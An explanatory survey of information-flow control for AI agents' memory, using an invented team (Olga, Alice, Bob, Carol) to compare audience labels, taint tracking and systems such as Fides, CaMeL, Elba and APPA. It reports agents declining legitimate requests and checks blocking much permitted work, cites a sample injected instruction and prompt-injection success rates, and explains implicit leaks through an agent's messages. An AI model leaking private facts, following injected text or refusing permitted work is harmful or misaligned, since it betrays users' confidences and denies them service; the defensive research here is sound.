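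In Olga's case, each taint label could name a person who may not see the data. An answer built from f1 and f2 would have the taints {Bob, Carol}, while the project channel accepts only {Carol}. Olga can check Bob's access separately from everyone else's by asking whether anything marked with his name can reach a place he reads. Each participant can therefore have a separate guarantee, which von Maltitz and colleagues consider an advantage for transparency. They also applied their method to a system that collects measurements from smartphones and found previously unknown bugs.

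The proof covers a simplified version of both approaches. The graph does not distinguish reading from writing, and it leaves out implicit flows, in which a program reveals something by whether it acts at all. The designer assigns labels to components in advance, so the labels do not follow individual messages through a run. If the whole agent is one component, it needs the taints of all three facts, {Alice, Bob, Carol}, and may send data only to Olga. To let the agent send data to anyone else, the designer would have to split it into a separate component for each audience.

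A second theorem extends the equivalence to components that remove taints, which correspond to trusted subjects in Bell–LaPadula. In one example, a smart home sends energy readings to the power company after an anonymiser removes the residents' location data. The theorem assumes that the anonymiser works. If Olga used a language model to remove mentions of Alice's leave from a launch plan and drew the model in the graph as a component that removes taints, the graph would satisfy the condition even if the model had left in a line about finding cover for March.

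## Labelling each memory with its audience

The Bell–LaPadula reading rule becomes practical for an agent if each memory item carries its audience as a label and each turn counts as a new subject. In August 2026, Liu proposed a rule of this kind. The software may add an item to the prompt only if every current viewer belongs to the item's audience. With V(C) for the viewers of a turn C and A(m) for the audience of an item m, the condition is

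V(C) ⊆ A(m).

The table applies this condition to the invented example. Olga counts as a viewer on every turn because the agent acts for her.

| Turn | Viewers | f1 (Alice's leave) | f2 (launch in May) | f3 (Carol's budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga alone | Olga | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Bob in private | Olga, Bob | Excluded | Admitted | Excluded |
| Project channel | Olga, Alice, Bob | Excluded | Admitted | Excluded |
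| Carol's server | Olga, Carol | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted |
| Unknown viewers | Possibly anyone | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

As with the Bell–LaPadula reading rule, whether the agent can use a memory depends on who will see the answer rather than who asks. Alice can therefore get an answer based on f1 in private but not in the project channel.

The label lists people, not the channel where they spoke, so if Olga, Alice and Bob start a second group on another messaging service, the agent can use f2 there without anyone copying it.

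### Two short proofs

Let Adm(C) be the set of items that the rule admits to turn C. Liu proves that the rule has two useful properties.

One-way confinement means that an item enters the prompt only if every viewer is in its audience. In symbols, if m ∈ Adm(C), then V(C) ⊆ A(m). This mostly restates the rule, but it holds regardless of what the item contains, how the search ranks it, or which model reads the prompt.

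Anti-monotonicity means that a turn with fewer viewers admits at least as many items:

if V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂), then Adm(C₂) ⊆ Adm(C₁).

To prove this, take any m ∈ Adm(C₂). Then V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂) ⊆ A(m), so m ∈ Adm(C₁). The viewers of Bob's private conversation are a subset of the project channel's viewers, so the agent can use any memory in that conversation that it can use in the channel. The same condition therefore keeps f1 from Bob and lets him recall f2 wherever he asks.

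### Unknown viewers and fixed audiences

A messaging service's member list for a conversation may be missing or out of date, or two sources may disagree about who is in it. Liu's software then fails closed, meaning that it treats the conversation as open to anyone and admits only public items, whose audience is everyone. A faulty member list could therefore leave Bob without an answer about the launch, but it would not reveal anything private.

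In a second paper, from September 2026, Liu defines "everyone" to include an imaginary participant who stands for any viewer the software can't identify. Only public items have this participant in their audience, so all other items stay out of a stranger's prompt. Without this participant, "everyone" would mean only the people the agent knows. If the agent knew only Olga, Alice, Bob and Carol, and all four met in one channel, anything they said there would count as public, and the agent could repeat it to a stranger.

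When the agent records something, Liu's software refuses to store the item if it can't tell who was present, because assuming that anyone might be there would make the item public. If it can tell, it fixes the item's audience at that moment, using the messaging service's records. Neither the model nor the text of the message can change the result. If Bob writes in the project channel that Carol may see his message, its audience is still Olga, Alice and Bob. In the September version, the audience can widen later only through a deliberate, authenticated decision about that particular item.

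Who was present when someone shared a fact is only a rough guide to what the agent may do with it. If Alice mentions an illness in the project channel, the rule lets the agent bring it up at any later meeting of the same three people, even if she doesn't want it to.

### Ten thousand synthetic histories

Liu first tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, including attempts to pry and cases with contradictory evidence about who was present. The software kept every forbidden item out of the prompts and included every permitted fact that the scenarios required. With the check switched off, it included a forbidden fact in all 79 cases, but Liu had designed the scenarios to produce that result. A version that used only one of the agent's memory stores also leaked nothing, but it missed three of the 79 permitted facts.

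The September experiment was much larger and tested whether the rule made the agent worse at finding information it was allowed to use. A program generated 10,000 histories of conversations among several people. It first set who was present, who could see each fact and which items would answer each question, then turned this into text using fixed templates. Liu built two memories with the audience check, one a plain store and the other a graph of relationships, and compared them with four other search methods. Each method ranked items by keywords and put up to five in the prompt.

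Recall@5 is the average share of the relevant, permitted items that appeared among those five. The recall figures below are for questions where the memory also held eight competing facts about other people.

| Method | Prompts | Prompts with a forbidden item | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank everything (unscoped) | 100,000 | 82,266 | 0.674 |
| Separate store for each session | 60,000 | 0 | 0.740 |
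| Rank everything, then drop forbidden items | 60,000 | 0 | 0.972 |
| Rank only items on every viewer's personal list | 60,000 | 0 | 0.972 |
| Audience check before ranking, both versions | 200,000 | 0 | 0.972 |

The zero for the audience check follows from how the software works. If the labels are right and the code applies the rule everywhere, a forbidden item can't enter a prompt, however many prompts a tester tries. The 200,000 prompts therefore tested for programming errors, and they provide little evidence about how the system would withstand an attacker who forged an identity. Liu also introduced 71 deliberate faults into the code, such as reversing the subset test, and the test suite caught all of them. This makes it more likely that the suite would have caught an accidental error of the same kind.

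Liu filled the generated histories with facts about other people that resembled the answers, so the 82% for unscoped search isn't an estimate of how often real agents put the wrong person's information in a prompt.

### Why the wrong person's facts reduce recall

The unscoped search put an average of 2.7 forbidden items into each affected prompt, filling about half of the five places. Suppose Bob asks when his rehearsal is, and the agent also has eight private messages about other people's rehearsals. Those messages use many of the same words as the one Bob needs, and some will rank above it. On questions about facts that had changed over time, unscoped recall fell from 0.974 with no competing facts to 0.616 with eight. The audience check removed the competing facts before ranking, so recall stayed at 0.974.

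With a separate store for each session, the search missed information that was in another conversation's store, so returning more results hardly helped. Recall rose from 0.740 with five results to 0.750 with more, then stopped rising. With the audience check, ten results were enough to find everything. In these histories, strict isolation therefore made the search miss about a quarter of the information that people had a right to recall. It would miss less for an agent whose users rarely refer to other conversations.

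Dropping forbidden items after ranking worked equally well only because the search had room for 20 results and there were just eight competing facts. In a store with more competing facts, an operator would need the search to return more results and would have to guess how many.

The personal lists produced the same recall because they implement the same rule in a different way. The software lists the items each person may see, then searches only those on every viewer's list.

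Liu also ran the six methods on 2,549 questions from three existing memory benchmarks, and all six had the same recall, so the check did not reduce recall on data that Liu had not written. These benchmarks can't show an advantage for the check because they contain no competing information from other audiences.

### The hypothesis that the experiment could not confirm

Liu had also predicted that the check would stop the model from mixing people up, for example by giving Bob the date of Alice's rehearsal when he asked about his own. GPT-5.6 Luna answered one question per history with each of three memory systems, and AI judges looked for such mistakes. They found none in 9,965 answers with the plain store, none in 9,966 with the graph, and seven in 9,984 with unscoped search.

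The plan, which Liu fixed before seeing the results, required the experiment to confirm both better recall and fewer confusions. It confirmed only better recall, so the joint hypothesis was not established. The statistical method was too cautious for confusions this rare. With about 10,000 histories, it subtracts at least 0.0017 from the observed difference to allow for chance, and that difference was only about 0.0007. Even 17 confusions with unscoped search and none with the others would not have been enough to confirm a reduction.

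All seven differences favoured the audience check. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Liu reports this calculation but had not planned it, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The low count also suggests that answers reveal little about the prompt, since most of the unscoped prompts held forbidden items.

In a smaller trial, Liu added the rule to an existing agent's memory software and asked for five answers in each of 42 scenarios. An AI reviewer marked 195 of the 210 answers correct. The other 15 came from three scenarios in which the agent wrongly declined to answer. In one of those scenarios, the search had ranked the right item second, so a correct audience check doesn't guarantee a useful reply.

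### Permissions from an access graph

An operator could instead specify in advance who may use what. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a system with two sets of permissions, both of which can change over time. One states which agents each user may call, and the other states which resources, such as databases, each agent may open. Every memory item records the agents and resources that contributed to it. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may use item m if

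agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t).

The user must have permission to call every agent that helped make the item, and the agent now serving the user must have permission to open every resource used to make it.

The access graph works well for information from a restricted database. Suppose an analyst has full access to a sales database but was absent when the agent summarised it for a colleague. The access graph can let the analyst use that summary, while Liu's rule would withhold it. If the operator later revokes the serving agent's access to the database, the agent can no longer use the old summary.

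This approach works less well for what people tell the same agent. Alice, Bob and Carol may all call Olga's agent, and f1 did not come from a restricted resource, so the formula would admit f1 when Bob asks his question. It would also admit f2 when Carol asks. Olga could give Carol's server a separate agent that only Carol may call, but Alice and Bob need to share one.

Only the system's division of memory into a private store for each user and a shared store can protect f1. In the experiments, GPT-4o rewrote items before the system saved them, following instructions to redact, anonymise or paraphrase, so whether information about Alice's leave reaches the shared store depends partly on a language model. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their use of language models can occasionally lead to policy breaches.

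Their tests mainly measured efficiency. Five users asked questions about 609 news articles, and sharing memory reduced calls to the article collections by up to 61% when half the questions overlapped. In another test, the researchers granted and withdrew permissions in stages, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. Neither result shows how often one user's private remarks would reach another user.

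### Audiences chosen from the content

Liu's rule also keeps harmless information private. If the agent discovers a bug in a software library while helping Alice, it isn't allowed to use that discovery when Bob runs into the same bug. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a system that tries to avoid this loss by having a language model help decide how widely to share each lesson.

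MIXUA labels each memory with one of four audiences: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, any user with one agent, or everyone. It first splits the record of a task into a reusable part and a protected part, then passes them to separate writers. Anything from the protected part can go only into its owner's memory, but this restriction does not cover a private fact that ends up in the reusable part.

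Sharing memory improved task success. With five users and seven agents, memory that stayed with one user and one agent raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points over no memory, while MIXUA raised it by up to 16. Wang and colleagues also planted private facts in the agents' working files and later looked for them in memory that other users could read. They found one in at most 0.02% of checks. Harmless preferences, such as how a user liked dates written, turned up in other users' memory more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks, depending on the version.

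A rate of 0.02% may be acceptable for a team of programmers. But it was measured on planted facts, and a different model or a less obvious secret could produce a different rate. MIXUA also has no audience label for a group, so the launch date would have to belong to one user or be open to all users, including Carol.

### Mistaken identity

Liu's rule is only as reliable as the software that identifies each viewer, and OpenClaw has misidentified people through at least two flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US government's software flaw database, reports that versions before 2026.5.7 checked Discord users by their display names, which users can change, instead of their permanent IDs. Anyone could gain another person's access by taking a name on the list of permitted users. OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* describes a similar flaw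 on Telegram, where a username can pass to a new person. The fix accepts only numeric IDs and warns operators whose lists still contain names. These lists controlled who could use the agent, not who could see each item, but an audience check that relied on the same names would have failed in the same way.

Mistakes in the other direction are less harmful. If the software fails to recognise that Alice's email address and chat account belong to the same person, she can't recall f1 by email. An incomplete list of viewers is more dangerous. The software needs the project channel's full list of members, because someone who reads the channel without writing is still a viewer.

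Liu compared four ways of handling identity evidence that was missing, outdated, contradictory or otherwise faulty. The study created 13 opportunities to expose a forbidden item and 43 to recall a permitted one.

| Policy until someone settles the identity | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on despite the doubt | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Admit only public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
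| Delay giving new items an audience | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Restrict items to the owner | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

Restricting items to the owner worked best in these tests because Olga could still use them while the identity was in doubt. Every decision was correct once the identities were settled. But the tests were small and constructed, and a cautious policy helps only if the software detects a problem. The software would not fail closed if an impostor's account looked entirely normal.

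### People who join and leave

Suppose Carol joins the project channel after the launch has moved to May. The viewers are now Olga, Alice, Bob and Carol, but f2's audience does not include her, so the agent can no longer use the date there. This protects anything the others said before she arrived.

*Foundations For Group-Centric Secure Information Sharing Models* (Krishnan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes a strict join from a liberal join. After a strict join, a new member may read only what others add from then on, while a liberal join also gives access to earlier material. The paper compares the strict version to a meeting room where people hear only what is said while they are present. For example, a committee member who leaves while the others discuss her paper should not be able to look up that discussion when she returns.

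A strict join is more disruptive with an agent than with a shared folder. In a folder, each person opens files separately, so the newcomer's restrictions affect nobody else. An agent writes one reply for the whole channel, so when Carol joins, Alice and Bob also lose its help with everything they discussed there earlier, unless they ask in private.

The restriction may also be pointless. Some messaging services show new members the channel's history, so Carol could scroll up and read the launch date the agent was withholding. A liberal join would suit such a channel, but the software would have to widen the audiences of the old items. Someone with the authority to widen them should make that decision.

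If Bob leaves the channel, he remains in the audience of f2 and can still ask the agent about it in private. Krishnan and colleagues call this a liberal leave. It is reasonable if he has only moved to another project, since he already knows the date. If he has left the company, Olga will probably want a strict leave, which ends his access to everything from the group. In Liu's design, she can do this by removing him from every stored audience. The removal can only reduce what the agent reveals, and Olga keeps access to every item, but Liu has not tested it. For a strict leave from just this channel, the software would need to check where each item came from, because removing Bob from every audience would also end his access to items from elsewhere.

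The timing of such changes also matters. *Zanzibar*, an account of Google's permission system by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the "new enemy" problem. In one example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks a colleague to add new material. If the system checks an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new material. The system prevents this by storing a time marker with each version of a document and never checking that version against permissions older than the marker.

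An agent that sets a memory's audience permanently when it records the memory can make a lasting error if its member list is briefly out of date. Suppose Olga removes Bob from the project channel and Alice then mentions her leave there. If the agent still has the old member list, it records the audience as Olga, Alice and Bob. Updating the list a minute later does not correct the recorded audience, so the agent may still tell Bob about Alice's leave if he asks months later.

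People can also join while the agent is writing. Liu checks permissions once for each call to the model, so later changes apply only from the next call. If Carol joins after the software has put f2 in the prompt but before the agent replies, she may read the launch date. The software could check the member list again just before posting and start over if someone had joined.

### Facts that people learn elsewhere

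Alice might tell Bob about her leave over lunch. The agent doesn't know about this conversation, so it still withholds f1 from him. He may find that odd, but the rule is working as intended.

If Bob then tells the agent in private that Alice is on leave in March, the agent has two items about the same fact, one with the audience Olga and Alice and the other with the audience Olga and Bob. It cannot use either one in the project channel, even though everyone there knows about the leave.

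To fix this, the software could combine the two audiences when it finds the same fact recorded for both. Liu deliberately leaves this out because the software would have to judge what the items mean. If Bob knew only that Alice was away, the software could reveal the medical reason by treating his message as equivalent to f1. Bob could also test a guess by telling the agent that Alice was on medical leave and seeing whether it began to discuss the subject in the channel. Liu accepts that the agent will sometimes withhold a fact that everyone present already knows.

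### A private turn that sends a message to Bob

Suppose Olga, alone with the agent, asks it to plan the launch and tell Bob what he needs to do. She is the only viewer, so the rule admits f1, f2 and f3. The agent then uses a messaging tool to write to Bob: "Alice is on medical leave in March, so please run the rehearsal." Bob has now learned about the leave, even though the software followed the rule at every step.

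This can happen because the rule covers what the model reads but not where its output goes. It corresponds to the first Bell–LaPadula rule without the second. Liu's guarantee explicitly excludes the agent's actions.

Olga's software could treat Bob as a viewer from the start. Only f2 would then enter the prompt, so the message could not reveal Alice's leave. But the agent would plan the launch as if Alice were available in March, even though Olga had asked in private so that it could use everything in its memory.

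It is better to plan in one turn, with Olga as the only viewer, and write to Bob in a new turn, with a fresh prompt and both of them as viewers. The second turn still needs an instruction, and if the model writes it, it may explain why Bob has to run the rehearsal. If Olga writes "ask Bob to run the rehearsal" herself, she decides what he learns, including anything he can guess from the request.

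This works only if the software knows early enough that Bob will receive something. An agent often decides to send a message halfway through a task, after it has read items that the recipient isn't allowed to see. The software then has to check the message against the audiences of everything that could have influenced it, so items must keep their labels after they enter the prompt.

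## Taint tracking through a language model

Olga's software can use taint tracking to keep a memory item's label attached while the agent works on a message to Bob. Taint tracking labels data where it enters a program (a source), passes the labels on to everything the program computes from that data, and checks them at each sink. Security researchers have long used it on ordinary software. TaintDroid, for example, follows private data through apps on Android phones.

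Information can travel from a source to a sink in two ways, and this short program contains both:

```
text = "The launch is in " + launch_month
if alice_on_leave:
    helper = "Bob"
else:
    helper = "Alice"
```

The program copies the launch month (f2) into `text`. This is an explicit flow, so a tracker gives `text` the label of f2. The value of `helper` contains no part of f1, but anyone who sees it can tell whether Alice is on leave, because f1 decides which line runs. This is an implicit flow, and a tracker that follows only copying and arithmetic would leave `helper` unlabelled.

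To cover implicit flows, a tracker can also keep a label for the program's current position, which combines the labels of all the conditions that led there. *SPA* (2026) describes a defence of this kind for agents with lasting memory, in which software checks the agent's plan step by step. For a step with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the label is

λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where pc is the label of the current position and ⊔ is the lattice join. For audiences the join is the intersection, so `helper` gets the audience of f1, Olga and Alice.

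### Why a model's output gets every label

A tracker can follow an ordinary program closely because each instruction has known inputs. In a language model, any token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt may affect any token in the output. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory, warns that coarse labels therefore lead to "severe taint explosion."

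*Sightline* (2026) explains why it is risky to drop the labels of items that seem to have played no part in the output. The model gives at least a little attention to every input, and an input it barely attends to can still determine the output. Removing an item and getting the same answer does not prove that the item was irrelevant either. If f1 and a calendar entry both record Alice's leave, the agent would still suggest Bob after either one is removed.

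The safe default is to give the output the labels of all the inputs. When labels specify who may see an item, this means only people entitled to see every item in the prompt may see the reply. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, nobody can currently assume anything less restrictive. This default is sound, meaning it never admits anyone excluded by the label of an input that influenced the reply.

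### How Fides tracks labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent with this default built in. Its central component is a planner, ordinary software that receives each message and then queries the model, calls a tool or returns the final answer.

Every message has a label with two parts: whether the content is trusted, and who may read it. Tools label their results, either as a whole or field by field, so the date of an email can have a different label from its text. In the simplest version, the planner adds each new message to the conversation history and updates the history's label:

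ℓ(history) ← ℓ(history) ⊔ ℓ(message).

Each new model output gets the label of the history the model has read. Before each tool call, code outside the model checks the labels against a policy. A policy for consequential actions, such as payments, can require that only trusted data influenced the call. A confidentiality policy requires every recipient of the text to have the right to read it, which is the subset test from Liu's audience rule.

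Suppose Olga privately asks the agent to plan the launch and tell Bob what he needs to do. After the agent reads f1, f2 and f3, Olga is the only permitted reader of the history. Both Olga and Bob would be able to see the message to Bob, and the software blocks it because {Olga, Bob} is not a subset of {Olga}. This prevents the leak, but it would also block a message that said only "the launch is in May."

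Fides avoids some of these refusals by hiding data from the planning model. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the history, the planner stores it in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the history, whose label then stays the same. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a separate, isolated model, which has no tools, to work on the contents. Olga's request might then run as follows:

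1. The memory search returns f1, f2 and f3. The planner stores them as m1, m2 and m3, and the planning model sees only these names.
2. The isolated model writes a launch plan from all three. The plan goes into a new variable that only Olga may read.
3. The isolated model writes a note for Bob from m2 alone. Olga, Alice and Bob may read this note.
4. The planning model calls the messaging tool with Bob as the recipient and the note's variable as the text. The software inserts the text, checks its label and sends it.

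If the model had chosen the plan instead of the note, the check would have stopped the message. Olga gets a plan based on everything in the agent's memory, and Bob gets the launch date.

The third step is difficult because the model has to pick m2 without reading it. In Fides, a variable's name records the tool and field it came from, which may not be enough to choose by. Bob's note also can't include the fact that he has to cover for Alice in March, which is probably what Olga most wanted him to know. Choosing different variables wouldn't solve that problem, because somebody has to authorise a release before he can be told.

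Olga's request needs a label too. By default, Fides treats the user's messages as trusted and public. This works for "tell Bob what he needs to do," but if Olga wrote "Alice is on medical leave, so ask Bob," the default label would let the agent tell Bob about Alice's medical leave. An operator with several users would need to label the owner's messages more carefully.

### Yes-or-no answers and implicit flows

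Sometimes the planning model needs to know what a variable contains before it can choose the next step. It can open the variable, but the history then takes on the variable's label. It can instead ask the isolated model a question and restrict the reply to "yes" or "no", or to a short list of options. Fides records this restriction in the label, and a policy can make an exception for answers that carry so little information.

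Costa and colleagues designed this mainly to defend against prompt injection, where it makes sense because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. It works less well for confidentiality, because a one-bit answer can itself be secret, such as the answer to "Is Alice on medical leave in March?"

Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It blocks forbidden explicit flows, but an observer may still learn something from the agent's tool calls and their order. Suppose the planning model opens f1 and then sends Bob the note about the launch date only if Alice is away. A policy that checks only the text would let the note through, because the text came from f2. If Bob knew this rule, he could infer from the note's arrival that Alice is on leave. The position label in *SPA* would include f1 at that point and block the message.

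Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker property because, they argue, noninterference would effectively bar an agent from calling any tool that might write somewhere public once it had called a tool able to read secrets. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the first version of the work by Garby and colleagues, adds that Fides's guarantee assumes a deterministic model.

### Benchmark results for Fides

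Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o, 152 prompt injections succeeded against a basic planner without label checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against any planner, according to the researchers' own review of the successes AgentDojo had recorded. The benchmark had counted some attacks as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool call.

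The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each planner completed when nobody attacked it.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks halved the basic planner's completion rate, from 84% to 42%, and Fides raised it to 50%. The travel tasks were an exception. The policy allowed many of their tools to run after the agent had read untrusted data, so the checks didn't lower the basic planner's completion rate, while GPT-4o often mishandled Fides's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

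Many of the remaining failures were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. For example, some banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy blocked payments after the agent had read the untrusted file.

AgentDojo didn't test how well an agent works when it has to hide one colleague's facts while writing to another, as with Alice and Bob. Each task serves one user, and the attacks come from planted text. In the experiments, Fides hid data only when it was untrusted, never because some people weren't allowed to read it. The results do show that the checks can stop injected instructions, and roughly how much they affect the agent's performance.

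### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) uses similar checks but has the model plan earlier. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the agent first writes code to solve the task, and software can then analyse how control and data move through that code.

| Point of comparison | Fides | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When the model plans | After each tool result, with restricted data hidden | Once, before it reads any data |
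| Where the software tracks data | In messages, the history and variables | In the values of the generated program |
| When the software checks the policy | Before each tool call | While an interpreter runs the program |
| Who reads restricted text | The isolated model, or the planning model if it opens a variable | An isolated model |

Because CaMeL plans first, nothing in a memory item can change its program. A hostile instruction such as "forward all notes to this address" would never reach the planning model, but neither would a useful one, such as a stored note saying that the client must approve any new rehearsal date. Fides could open that note, accept the narrower label and revise its plan. CaMeL could handle the requirement only if its program already provided for it.

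In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policy checks, but only 4 to 6 with them. Fides completed a larger share of its Slack tasks, but the two studies used different models and policies, so this doesn't show that Fides is better. In both studies, the checks prevented a large share of legitimate work.

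### Label creep in numbers

Both systems lose tasks partly because of label creep. As an invented example, suppose ten people besides Olga use her agent, and each has an independent 0.8 probability of being allowed to see any given item. If the agent reads five items together, a person may see the reply only if they are allowed to see all five. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so on average about 3.3 of the ten people may see the reply. The last column gives the probability that three particular people, such as the members of a channel, may all see it.

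| Items read together | Expected readers out of ten | Chance that three particular people may all read the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 51% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 26% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1% |

Most people may see most items, yet the agent can almost never use five of them in a reply to a group of three.

Real audiences are not independent, which often makes the problem smaller. If all five items came from the project channel, reading all five would leave the same audience as reading one. But if the agent also reads f1, which is private, Bob is no longer allowed to see the result, however many items came from the channel.

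Label creep gets worse when an agent keeps its label between tasks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated teams of agents, without using a language model. Any agent that had seen sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on. Each task consisted of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. The study counted how many calls introduced such data or ran after the agent had already seen some.

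The spread of labels depended on how the agents were connected. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, a star, in which a coordinator relays everything, had about 5 percentage points more affected calls than an ideal network with only the direct links the task required. A ring had about 3 points more. Agents that relay data for others pick up labels they don't need, so denser networks, which need less relaying, had fewer affected calls. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread too.

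None of these arrangements eliminated the loss. An affected call is only a proxy for lost usefulness, since a policy might still allow it. Olga's agent avoids the worst case by starting each turn with a new prompt and label, but creep still happens within a turn and in the notes the agent saves from it.

### Remedies that keep the labels sound

One way to let more people see an answer is to have the model regenerate it from fewer inputs. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for the inputs that influenced an answer and apply only those inputs' labels to it. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, the software finds a subset of the prompt that gives a comparable answer, then has the model write a new answer from that subset alone.

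If Olga asks for a message to Bob and the prompt contains all three facts, the software might find that f2 is enough. The model then writes a second answer from f2 alone, and that answer has the audience of f2. Keeping the first answer and removing the label of f1 would be unsafe, because the model had read about Alice's leave before writing it, and the experiment with PINs and random numbers showed that a model can reveal a secret in an answer on another subject.

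In the version published in 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues report that their method gave a more permissive label than a baseline in over 85% of cases in an agent setting. In the baseline, a model predicted the label by introspection. The method requires extra calls to the model and may reduce quality.

The label is sound for the new text because the model wrote it without reading the omitted items. But the choice of items can still carry information. Suppose the software releases a message only when f2 alone gives as good an answer as the full prompt. Bob then gets a message if Alice is not on leave but none if she is, because her leave makes the two answers differ. Using the same subset in both cases would prevent this leak, but then the software could not choose the subset according to its influence.

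Another remedy confines the reading of restricted data to a separate computation. In Elba, a system by Zhou and colleagues, the model writes programs in Haskell, whose type system limits what a program can do. A library keeps a current label that tightens with everything the program reads. A function called `toLabeled` runs part of the program separately, lets the label tighten there, and returns the result in a sealed container. The main program's label stays the same unless the program opens the container.

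This resembles the side conversations in the LLMbda calculus. Unlike an isolated model without tools, the agent inside the separate part can call tools, since the label checks still apply to it. Olga's agent could use f1 to plan there, then go on talking to Bob about other things. It could not send Bob the result, because the sealed container keeps f1's audience.

Zhou and colleagues proved that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, as long as the software checks each generated program before running it. The proof treats the model as a function that may return anything, so it does not depend on the model's output, though it does depend on the language, the library and the labels.

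With the policies on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. With them off, it completed 14 to 18. It took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because it queries the model again as data arrives. The researchers also simulated a worst case in which the attacker's text replaced the instructions of any agent that read an injection. In 735 runs for each model, none of these attacks succeeded with the policies on, while 16% to 42% succeeded without them. In this test, the policies reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

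### APPA's partial labels and branches

The systems described so far need a label on everything, but many operators have old, unlabelled notes and tools. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) allows for these. Its label consists of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. As the agent reads, the set can only shrink and the trust can only fall.

Data without a label enters the history as "unknown", and the agent can keep working without a label until it tries to send something. A registered function, called a cast, must then assign the data an audience no wider than a preset limit. If no cast applies, the software refuses to send it. An operator can start with partly labelled data and add labels where refusals become a nuisance. This is sound if every cast is at least as strict as the correct label. If a language model does the casting, its mistakes can let data reach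 recipients who shouldn't have it, but only those within the limit.

APPA also checks the label that the history would have after a tool call, because some tools read and send data in one step. If a tool emailed Bob a summary of Olga's private notes, a check of the history before the call would find nothing private. APPA first adds the notes' expected label to the history's label, so it blocks the call. After a tool returns data, a second check compares the data with what the tool declared before the model can read it.

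Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a history is too restricted for a message to Bob, reading more cannot fix it, because the set of readers never grows. The agent can avoid this problem by reading restricted data in a temporary branch, which starts with the main history's label. If the agent abandons the branch, the main label is unchanged. Otherwise, the branch can return a value in a form fixed beforehand, such as a yes-or-no answer or a number within set limits.

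Kravchenko and colleagues point out that checking a value's form does not make the value public. "Yes" still has the same audience as f1 unless the operator has explicitly authorised a wider one. An attacker who controls the branch can also choose a false answer in the right form.

APPA completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and instructions, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. These runs repeated 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be. On 20 simulated company workflows, APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of runs. Completion fell more when the researchers removed APPA's suggestions for how to proceed after a refusal (to 35%) than when they removed branches (to 56.5%).

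Two setups based on Fides completed 36% to 46% of the same workflows, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for these setups themselves, but the policies lacked several rules that the workflows tested, such as which exact recipients were allowed, so the comparison is not a fair test of Fides's design. On the other benchmark, one of the Fides setups completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek V4 Flash, although it let some attacks through.

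### Remedies that estimate influence

Other researchers try to work out whether a particular item reached a particular message. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which examines the agent's logs after a run. It looks for signs of a source in the output, starting with the cheapest:

1. It adds a unique string to the source and checks whether the string appears in the output.
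2. It measures how much of the wording the two have in common.
3. It compares their meanings, using the same kind of number lists that agents use to search memory.
4. It repeats this comparison with small pieces of the source, in case one sentence in a long document mattered.

If all of these fail, NeuroTaint asks a model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained something neutral. This can catch implicit flows. Comparing meanings would probably catch a message that says "Alice is off sick in March", because it resembles f1. The message "Please run the rehearsal" doesn't resemble f1, but the agent might not have sent it to Bob without f1. Both the answer and its confidence score are the model's own estimates.

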